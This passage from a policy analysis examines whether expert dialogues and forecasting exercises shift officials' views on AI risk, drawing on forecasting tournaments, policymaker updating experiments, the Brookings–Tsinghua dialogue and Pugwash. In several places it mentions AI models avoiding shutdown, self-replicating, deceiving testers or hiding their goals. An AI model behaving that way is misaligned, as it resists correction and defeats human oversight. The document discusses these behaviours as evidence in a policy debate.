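The first was a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Some were specialists in particular threats to humanity, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded good arguments.

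Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely because their forecasts for 2100 couldn't soon be proved wrong. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, a mistake that a dialogue could correct without changing anyone's view of AI itself.

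Critics of the tournament suggested a simpler explanation, that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case. The tournament covered many subjects besides AI, and some of the AI experts may have known little about extinction arguments either. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this explanation with an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

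The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history. The participants then argued on an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent in which they had to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk, including one from DeepMind. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80, an amount of time few officials will ever give to AI risk.

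The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

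Those three worried participants had as much reason as before to think AI dangerous, but they thought people were more likely to do something about it. A person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is therefore an awkward measure of concern, because it combines how dangerous they think the technology is with how well they expect people to respond. A successful dialogue between governments could lead an informed observer to lower that estimate.

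The eight weeks do seem to have improved understanding. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys. However, one reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The worried group had put that claim at the top of its own summary. Still, the sceptics apparently learned a great deal about the argument without coming to believe it, so better understanding may not lead to agreement, even among careful people with plenty of time.

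Another reader thought the result should trouble those who are worried about AI, because a case that fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, even after long argument, may be weak. That inference is reasonable, and people who run dialogues should take it seriously, since failing to persuade someone isn't always a failure of communication. But Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen people who strongly disagreed, and the sceptics had already kept their views through one round of debate. An undecided person might have moved further. Most of the exchange was also in writing or by video, and the institute wonders whether more time together in person would help.

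### What the disagreement turned on

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Together, the participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether an independent group such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if METR found this, and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without such a finding.

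Even so, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. For a typical pair of opponents, the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Part of the reason is that an event that would change someone's estimate a lot can still be unlikely to happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a sceptic who begins at 1% and thinks the event has a 20% chance of occurring. Her estimate would rise to about 3.4% if it occurs, still far below 25%, and fall to about 0.4% if it does not.

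The worried group and the sceptics both gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts of very bad outcomes were much closer over the next thousand years than over the period to 2100. For the longer period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of at least one of several outcomes such as extinction or the loss of half the world's population.

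The two groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group was more willing to follow long arguments, and started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. In Koçak and colleagues' podcast interviews, pessimistic conclusions about AI likewise relied on slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47). A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the worried side needs longer arguments because it predicts a break with history, while the other side can point out that nothing like this has happened before. If so, better explanations won't remove the need for a long argument, but observations can replace some of its steps. For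 example, if an existing model tries to avoid being shut down in a test, a speaker no longer has to argue that a model might do this.

People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe may still agree about what to do. Several sceptics regarded their own estimates as alarmingly high given the stakes. One thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. So an official who leaves a dialogue with a 1% estimate might still give the problem as much priority as the organisers hope, even though a survey that measured only probability estimates would count her as a sceptic.

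### What happened next

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's predictions against what had happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

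The results so far don't show whether the worried group's long-term estimates deserve more trust than the other group's. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which covered climate technology, bioweapons and other subjects as well as AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to 2100.

Superforecasters have since come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked them how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity was to its century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The superforecasters'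 average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's answers barely changed. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in about nine months.

The published averages don't show why people changed their answers, and the survey may not have asked. An obvious possible cause is the many new AI capabilities that appeared during those months. People who expect AI to have a large impact also don't necessarily fear it. About 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, a higher share than among the experts.

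The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent figures on the dangers of AI come from May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI develops slowly and 10% if it develops quickly. The questions and respondents differ from those of 2022, so these figures can't show whether the old gap on extinction has closed. They do suggest that superforecasters are willing to predict serious harm from AI. A dialogue that begins with accidents and attacks on this scale would probably meet less resistance from sceptics than one that begins with extinction.

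### Mayors and reminder letters

Unlike forecasters, elected officials have the power to act on what they believe. Economists have run experiments on how officials respond to research, though not to research on AI. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues gained access to thousands of mayors through a Brazilian association of municipalities.

In an experiment by Hjort and colleagues, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. To see the result of a real study, they were willing to give up part of a small experimental budget, worth about $36 on average. Those who saw the result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study was large, but about a quarter didn't change their estimates. The researchers found little sign that officials interpreted the results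 to suit what they already thought, although the data could not rule out a small bias.

The other experiment tested whether information changes what governments do. Letters reminding people to pay their taxes are cheap, and several randomised trials had shown that they work. At a convention for mayors, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about this research and did not invite 937 others. The session competed with other events and networking, and 38% of the invited mayors came. Each attendee received a printed summary to take home.

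Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in each town whether it sent such letters. About 32% of towns whose mayors were not invited did. Among mayors who came because of the invitation, attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Since fewer than four in ten invited mayors came, the average effect of an invitation was about 4 points.

That is still a large effect for a 45-minute session. Mayors who had attended also held different beliefs about the letters more than a year later, and there were signs that their tax officials did too. The session seems to have worked by telling mayors that the letters are effective, but Hjort and colleagues can't exclude other explanations. Some mayors may not have known that such letters existed, or the session may have made unpaid taxes a higher priority for them. A recommendation without any research behind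 it might have been just as effective. This matters for AI dialogues because a meeting could draw an official's attention to AI, or persuade her to adopt a measure, without improving her understanding of the risk.

### How officials weigh evidence

Officials who change their beliefs may still change them by the wrong amount. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments run at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. The policymakers who took part were mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, the kind of people who brief ministers too busy to read research. The participants also included aid-agency staff and researchers.

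The policymakers knew less about the programmes than the researchers did, but they expected larger benefits and were more certain of them. This makes it harder to teach officials about AI, since people who are already sure of their view have less reason to revise it.

Vivalt and Coville then showed people new results and compared their reactions with those of an ideal reasoner. Someone who follows Bayes' rule in this setting should revise an estimate as follows:

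new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate),

where k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2. A study then finds a rise of 5 points. If the study is precise, with a standard error of 1, then k = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and her estimate should go up to 4.6. If it is imprecise, with a standard error of 4, then k = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and she should only go up to 3.4.

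People didn't distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. They also changed their views more after good news about a programme than after bad news. These two biases could lead them to expect benefits almost 10% larger than an ideal reasoner would, and to be too sure of their estimates. The range they were 95% confident in was 31% narrower than it should have been. Researchers showed much the same biases as officials, so technical training doesn't seem to remove these biases.

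An audience that neglects precision could react to one striking AI experiment almost as strongly as to a result that several laboratories have repeated. That might raise concern, but it would harm understanding. Vivalt and Coville found that showing people the sample size instead of a confidence interval partly corrected this neglect. A speaker at a dialogue could apply this by saying how many models researchers tested and in how many trials the models misbehaved.

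Evidence is mixed on whether officials prefer good news, which might lead them to discount warnings. One of the two studies found this tendency, but Hjort and colleagues did not find it in the mayors they studied. In both studies, "bad news" meant that a programme worked less well than people had hoped, which is very different from hearing that a technology could escape human control.

Officials also care where advice comes from. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programmes. The policymakers would accept a programme that raised school enrolment by 5.4 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it, and by 6.4 points less if the evidence came from their own country. The mayors in Hjort's study, by contrast, gave American studies as much weight as studies from developing countries,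 but they were not offered a Brazilian study. If officials treat advice on AI the same way, a ministry may take a warning more seriously from its own scientist who attended a dialogue than from a more famous foreigner.

### Why AI risk is a harder case

A mayor who learned about reminder letters could start sending them the next week, without a new law or anyone else's agreement. If the letters failed, she would lose some money on postage. About a third of towns already sent them. The research consisted of randomised trials that all measured whether people paid their taxes, and she could later check the result against her own town's revenue.

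An official who hears about loss of control has none of these advantages. No one can run a trial to measure the risk of human extinction, and estimates from the experts who might advise her differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The proposed measures, such as holding back a powerful model until its makers show it is safe, could be very expensive and might achieve little if rival countries carry on. If she acts and nothing terrible happens, she will never know whether she prevented a disaster or wasted the money. She can also put off a decision by asking for more research, which may be reasonable in her position.

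For these reasons, it would be a mistake to expect a 45-minute session on AI risk to raise the adoption of safety measures by 10 percentage points. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information is enough for policies that are harder and more expensive than letters. But their results are evidence against the idea that politicians ignore research or hear only what suits them, so a general unwillingness to learn is probably not what makes AI risk a hard subject for officials.

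Some AI risk topics are also more like the letters than others. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is cheaper than halting development, and an official can copy the rule from a place that already has one. Evidence that a current model deceives its testers is easier to check than a forecast for 2100. A dialogue focused on these topics would be closer to the conditions under which Hjort's mayors changed their minds and acted, but it would leave out some of what worries the scientists most.

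### Who moves, and for how long

These results suggest that dialogues are more likely to change the minds of first-time guests than of regular participants. The scientists who come year after year resemble the Harvard experts and the veteran forecasters, whose estimates hardly changed. An official attending a first briefing is more like the Harvard newcomers, whose average estimate rose by 12 points. Her estimate may not rise as much, because the newcomers chose to come, had no department to defend, and could give an opinion without committing themselves to anything. But a smaller change could still matter more in an official, because she has authority.

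It is much less certain how long such a change would last. Kestin and Soares surveyed people on the same evening, and Field used a single questionnaire. Only the study of reminder letters followed officials for more than a year, and towns that adopted the letters had to keep sending them, which gave those officials a continuing reason to think about the subject. A deputy minister who hears a talk on loss of control of AI may have no similar task when she returns home.

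An official's colleagues may influence her more than the talk she heard. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would have changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects trust more than conformity, since people assume that if others whose judgement they respect have changed their minds, there must be surprising new evidence. An official who is the only person in her ministry to be persuaded by a dialogue lacks that support, but two or three respected colleagues who changed their minds together might persuade others.

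## How do ideas travel from the meeting to governments?

Few of the officials who set AI policy will ever attend a dialogue. Most will get its ideas secondhand, usually in a shorter form, and those ideas will compete for their attention with everything else they have to read that week.

### Routes into a ministry

The simplest route is for a participant who once worked in government to tell former colleagues what she heard. One American participant in the Thailand talks of May 2024 told DefenseScoop that former officials can "basically debrief over a beer". The American team also met Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to see them again afterwards. The first meeting may matter more than it seems, because officials are more likely to listen to answers to questions they asked themselves.

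A written readout can reach people no participant knows, and its wording stays the same as people pass it on. But it has to be short, because busy officials may read only a page of what outsiders produce. R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that people in government have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and rely on outsiders to do them.

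People also carry ideas between jobs. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li cites Jade Leung, who worked at an Oxford research centre on AI governance and at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Li thinks Leung brought concepts and contacts from cross-border research into government. She probably did, but people learn far more from years at a research centre and an AI company than from a two-day meeting, so her career is weak evidence about dialogues.

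Officials can also use a dialogue to test a proposal without officially making it. For example, an American official might suggest a proposal to a participant, who raises it with a Chinese counterpart over dinner. If the counterpart reacts badly, the American government can deny any involvement. If he is interested, diplomats can raise it officially. A Founders Pledge interviewee called such proposals "trial balloons". Negotiators can use them to learn what the other side might accept, but this can work without anyone learning anything about AI.

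Ideas can also reach governments through espionage. A former senior American official in the Thailand group assumed that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans, and welcomed it, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster. Such a report may also reach people who would never read a think tank's paper. But an intelligence officer will probably report what the Americans want and what they can build, and leave out the discussion of how to test a model for deception. Either side can also use this route to mislead the other.

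Ideas can get lost at each handover. For example, if a point must pass through four people, each with a 60% chance of passing it on intact, it arrives intact only 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). A scientist who briefs the minister in person avoids three of the four handovers, which is a good reason for organisers to arrange for participants to meet senior officials, as the IDAIS scientists did in Beijing.

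Founders Pledge describes one message that did reach senior leaders. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. According to a former policymaker then at the Pentagon, Chinese officials signalled this fear through unofficial dialogues, and it reached American defence leaders, who telephoned their counterparts to say that no attack was coming. The account of the dialogues' role comes from one interview, but it is specific. The message travelled well because it was short, alarming and about something the Pentagon already understood, so everyone who heard it had a reason to pass it to their superiors. A warning that training might teach a model to hide its goals has none of these advantages.

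### Seven theories of change

Founders Pledge sets out seven theories of change, or ways that track 2 dialogues might produce results. The dialogues might give rivals better information about each other, or solve technical problems for diplomats who lack the time and expertise (a "diplomatic subsidy"). They might train experts whom governments later hire, support official talks, or keep contact going when a new administration loses interest. They might also draw attention to a neglected risk or provide a backchannel in a crisis.

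Several of these could succeed without improving anyone's understanding of AI. The 2020 backchannel, for example, worked because people knew whom to call. Salience is the theory closest to the claim that dialogues raise concern, and Founders Pledge considers it the strongest of the seven and the least discussed by writers on the subject. Busy officials deal with urgent problems, so they neglect threats that are a few years away. A dialogue can present such a threat to eminent scientists and elder statesmen in several countries at once, and they can raise it directly with people in power, including in China, where a foreign foundation can't easily pay for policy advocacy. A dialogue might even shame a government's experts into working on the problem if they repeatedly bring nothing while the other side brings long reports on AI misuse.

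Founders Pledge also considers dialogues cheap. In its experience, a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including rooms for a week and briefings before and after, so fourteen sessions would cost between $1.4 million and $4.2 million. Founders Pledge says this compares favourably with reaching the same people through research projects, roundtables and newspaper articles, but gives no figures for those. No one knows how many officials a session influences, so the cost of changing one official's mind can't be calculated.

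Founders Pledge calls one theory the strongest, which is hard to reconcile with its admission that its study "only partly validates" the theories and that it has not tried to rank them. It also has an interest in the answer, because it made or advised on a $100,000 grant for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The argument about salience gives good reasons why a minister might notice a risk, but no evidence that one did. A minister who makes AI her top priority because a famous friend is worried also hasn't yet learned the reasons for his worry.

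### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security is a good test of these theories because it has lasted since 2019 and its members have described it in some detail. At an event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy recalled that it grew out of a session on AI at a forum in July 2019. The first round followed that October. By June 2026 there had been fourteen, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

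Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood AI, including the ways AI systems fail. Later the participants worked through scenarios, many written by Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at the Hoover Institution. She described accidents involving AI-enabled weapons without saying which country was responsible, so nobody had to defend their own country. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed which dangers each side feared most.

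The dialogue's best-known product is a glossary. The American version, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared on 30 August 2024 and gained nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides proposed twenty terms about risk in February 2025, and that each then wrote its own definitions for nine of them.

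"Shared terms" therefore means a shared list of words with two sets of definitions. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, who helped lead the American side, explained in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the teams deliberately kept both sets because they wanted to compare the meanings their governments already used, rather than merge them into one weaker definition. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, said that discussing "meaningful human control" showed the group how differences in security culture and technical tradition lead people to see different risks.

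Readers can learn a good deal from the American glossary. Its entry on loss of control, for example, lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes. But some entries are idiosyncratic. The glossary counts a risk as existential if the event would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of humanity, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or habitable environment unusable, even temporarily. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration used a much higher threshold, so a Chinese official who relied on the glossary would misunderstand their estimates.

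Participants say the dialogue achieved more than a glossary. Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, said the group had agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and he was proud that Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima in November 2024. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps to pay for the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary with that endorsement. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the talks, said the early memos let participants answer people who argued that military AI should be rushed out because the other side didn't understand the dangers. Xiao, more modestly, thought the dialogue had built understanding and trust "among our experts", but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

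Some of this is easy to confirm. The glossary is public, and so are essays by members of both delegations, such as those in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Hass and Kahl reported the agreement on nuclear weapons in April 2024, seven months before Lima, so Kahl didn't invent it in hindsight. Meserole's claim is the most relevant to understanding, because it concerns what each side believed about the other's grasp of how AI fails. It is also the hardest to check, because Meserole named nobody who had changed their mind. No speaker at the event named an official who had used the dialogue's work.

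The participants seemed to understand one another's disagreements. Hass had noticed that the Chinese team was more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, confirmed that he didn't expect current methods to produce it. Xiao added that the question was fiercely debated within China. An American who knew only Lu's view could have wrongly concluded that it was the consensus there.

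### Does the research reach policymakers?

Li argues that ideas from track 2 meetings rarely reach governments. In Washington, the researchers who attend these meetings depend on private foundations and have little contact with the security think tanks that brief Congress. There is no mechanism for bringing the glossary into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency. In China, researchers' closer links to the state give them more influence at home but somewhat reduce trust in them abroad. Li recommends creating official links between track 2 groups and standards bodies, hiring more people from these groups into government, and briefing policymakers regularly.

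The point about standards is probably right, but the glossary may not be the best example. Although Li considers it more precise than anything the American government has produced on AI terminology, its American authors took many of the definitions from government publications, mainly the Defense Department's, so officials would often be reading definitions their own government had already published.

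Li's description of two separate worlds also fits safety researchers better than military specialists. Kahl had been an undersecretary of defence, and Jack Shanahan, who went to Thailand, had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. People like them can get meetings with officials. But their contacts are less useful when another party takes office, and Hass has heard scepticism about track 2 both inside government and since leaving it. Access gives a participant a chance to explain a risk, but the official may not learn much from the explanation.

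### What a joint statement adds

So far, ideas have travelled from a dialogue to one government at a time, which isn't enough for some purposes.

In a simple model, two countries each choose between restraint and racing. A country that chooses restraint gets 3 if the other does too, and 0 if the other races. A country that races gets 2 either way. If a country thinks the other will choose restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average. Restraint is therefore better than racing only if 3p > 2, so p must be greater than two thirds.

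These payoffs describe two worried countries. An unworried country might value racing at 4 and would race whatever the other did. Suppose private briefings worry both governments, so that the value of racing falls from 4 to 2 for each, but neither learns that the other has changed. If each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other is worried, p can be at most 0.4, and both will keep racing at least until each learns that the other is worried too.

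A confidential message only partly solves the problem. An American official may hear from a returning scientist that Beijing is worried. But Beijing will still race if it thinks Washington is unworried, so she also needs to know that Beijing has heard that Washington is worried, and that Beijing knows she has heard the same about Beijing. A joint public statement makes all of this common knowledge at once, because each signatory sees the other sign and knows that the other sees it too. Common knowledge of concern makes joint restraint possible, but both countries will still race if each expects the other to, because racing then yields 2 and restraint yields 0.

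A statement's effect also depends on who signs it. Most signatories of the IDAIS statements are scientists, who don't decide whether their countries race. Their signatures make it common knowledge that prominent scientists in both countries are worried, but an official should change her expectations of the other government only as far as she thinks those scientists influence it. The nuclear statement in Lima came from the two presidents, so it is more direct evidence of what their governments will do.

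Countries may also have a reason to deceive each other. In the example, a country that intends to race gains nothing by persuading the other to hold back. But if racing is worth 2.5 when the other restrains, because the racer gets ahead, that country has a reason to sign a statement it doesn't mean. Restraint is then worthwhile only if p exceeds 80%. Founders Pledge hopes that joint statements will ease the fear that one side is tricking the other into slowing down, and they can help, but they don't remove the incentive to deceive.

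### Did unofficial talks lead to official ones?

Several people credit track 2 with helping to bring about or shape the official talks between the United States and China. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, states in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that track 2 consensus statements "have informed" official negotiations. It cites Siddiqui and colleagues, whose comparison of documents can show where the two countries' positions overlap but not how they came to overlap. The dates of the track 2 meetings and the official talks are a better place to start.

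| Date | Unofficial talks | Official talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First Brookings–Tsinghua round | |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi endorse an AI dialogue |
| April 2024 | Hass and Kahl report agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | |
| 14 May 2024 | | Delegations meet in Geneva |
| August 2024 | First part of the glossary | |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi endorse human control of nuclear weapons |
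| February 2025 | Twelfth Brookings–Tsinghua round | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree to start a new dialogue |
| September 2026 | | First session of the new dialogue; plan for an incident channel |
| November 2026 | | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

Unofficial (track 2) talks began in 2019, and an official dialogue followed four years later. One participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been on the leaders' agenda in November 2023 without track 2, because officials had to become comfortable with a complicated subject before recommending it. This account is plausible and describes a real gain in understanding, but the participant was anonymous and had an interest in crediting the talks. AI could also have reached the agenda because ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, or because both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at the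 British summit that same month.

The Geneva meeting is evidence against track 2 dialogues having a strong influence on governments. Beforehand, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* advised the two governments to concentrate on a few concrete issues and warned that without common objectives they might create another forum for airing grievances. The governments then sent delegations with different expectations, and Hass later called the result "shambolic". Governments can ignore good advice, but if track 2 had given the two sides a shared understanding of what to discuss, it had not reached the people who prepared the meeting.

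The best case for transfer is Lima, where the presidents endorsed a principle that track 2 participants had already agreed on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. But the American government had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it didn't need to learn the principle from a dialogue in 2024. The two governments also had a working group on nuclear command and control that year, according to Kimmel. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with the understanding. If track 2 made a difference, it was most likely by showing each side that the other would accept the idea. Participants' recollections can't settle whether track 2 mattered, but either government's records of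 how it prepared for Lima could.

After Lima the official channel lapsed. A former official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. The Brookings–Tsinghua group kept meeting, as the theory about political change predicts, but its meetings did not get the governments to resume talks. Officials quoted in the same article say the governments returned to talks because both were alarmed by Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. The launch of Mythos seems to have drawn more attention to AI risk than six years of track 2 meetings had.

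The dialogues might still have influenced what the governments discussed once they were alarmed. In May 2026 Xiao recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. The resemblance is suggestive, but hotlines are an old idea, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the UN Security Council for something similar that same week. The people in charge had also changed since 2024, when the White House and the State Department led the American side. The 2026 talks began between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) places them within trade consultations. Whatever Pentagon officials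 had learned from their former colleagues may not have reached the Treasury.

The new talks have also done little so far to create common knowledge. While Bessent was negotiating in September, Trump announced that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" In November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) showed the two leaders still far apart in public. A Chinese official who wasn't at the talks would have trouble telling how worried the US government is.

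The dialogue's vocabulary has done no better at reaching governments. According to Berkowitz, the two governments agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence", a term the American glossary doesn't define. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expected before the first session that the negotiators would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Li says the glossary precisely defines "frontier model", but the American version has no entry for the term.

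## What did earlier scientists' meetings on dangerous technology achieve?

AI dialogues are so recent that most government records that could show their influence are still secret. Older meetings about dangerous technology have left archives, memoirs and, in a few cases, treaties. The best known are the Pugwash Conferences of the Cold War, which supporters of AI dialogues often cite as proof that such meetings can work.

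### The Pugwash Conferences

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that eleven prominent scientists, including Albert Einstein, had signed. It warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and called on scientists to meet. Two years later, 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, which became the first of a series that continues today.

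Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, describe the Pugwash conferences, whose format was much like that of the AI dialogues. A small committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. In the West it looked for scientists from both the left and the right, preferably with contacts in government. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule. The organisers set aside small rooms for private talks and arranged banquets, picnics and concerts. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. The participants hoped to pass their findings quietly to their governments.

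Western participants could criticise their governments, but officials often distrusted them. Communist governments picked scientists they considered reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. A Soviet scientist therefore had less freedom to disagree with official policy but a better chance of reaching the people who made it.

### The test ban

Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences discussed a ban on nuclear testing. Underground tests were the hardest problem because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors, but Soviet participants disliked that idea. Pugwash participants proposed using sealed seismic detectors, or "black boxes", instead. Founders Pledge reports that Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser,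 considered this idea a breakthrough.

The proposal helped move a deadlocked discussion along, but the governments never used it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two countries reached agreement by continuing to allow underground tests, which the black boxes were meant to detect.

Wiesner's own experience is better evidence that someone learned from the meetings. The historian Paul Rubinson traces it in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's book. After a conference in Canada in 1958, Wiesner told the president's science advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. After another in Moscow in 1960, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. The next year he joined the White House himself, where he could use what he had learned directly. In a 1987 letter he recalled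 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important" to his work on the ban.

That account is one man's memory from more than twenty years later, and other events also pushed the governments towards a treaty. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev from that month until the treaty was signed. Pugwash probably helped, but it is hard to say that the treaty depended on it.

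Any trust the scientists had built also did not spread far. At the Senate hearings on the treaty, conservative senators accused Soviet scientists of having lied to Wiesner in Moscow while their government planned more tests. Most senators assumed that the Soviets would cheat, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had to assure them that the treaty did not rest on trust.

### The argument against missile defence

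Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In the 1960s, both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which intercept incoming nuclear missiles. The argument that these defenses would make a country less safe is counterintuitive, so the treaty is a good test of whether scientists can teach such an idea to a rival government.

American scientists thought missile defence would speed up the arms race. Suppose a country wants to be sure that 100 of its warheads could reach their targets, and its rival builds a defence that stops half of all incoming warheads. The country can restore its threat by expanding its arsenal to 200 warheads, which is simpler and cheaper than building a defence. If both sides do this, they will have more weapons without being any safer.

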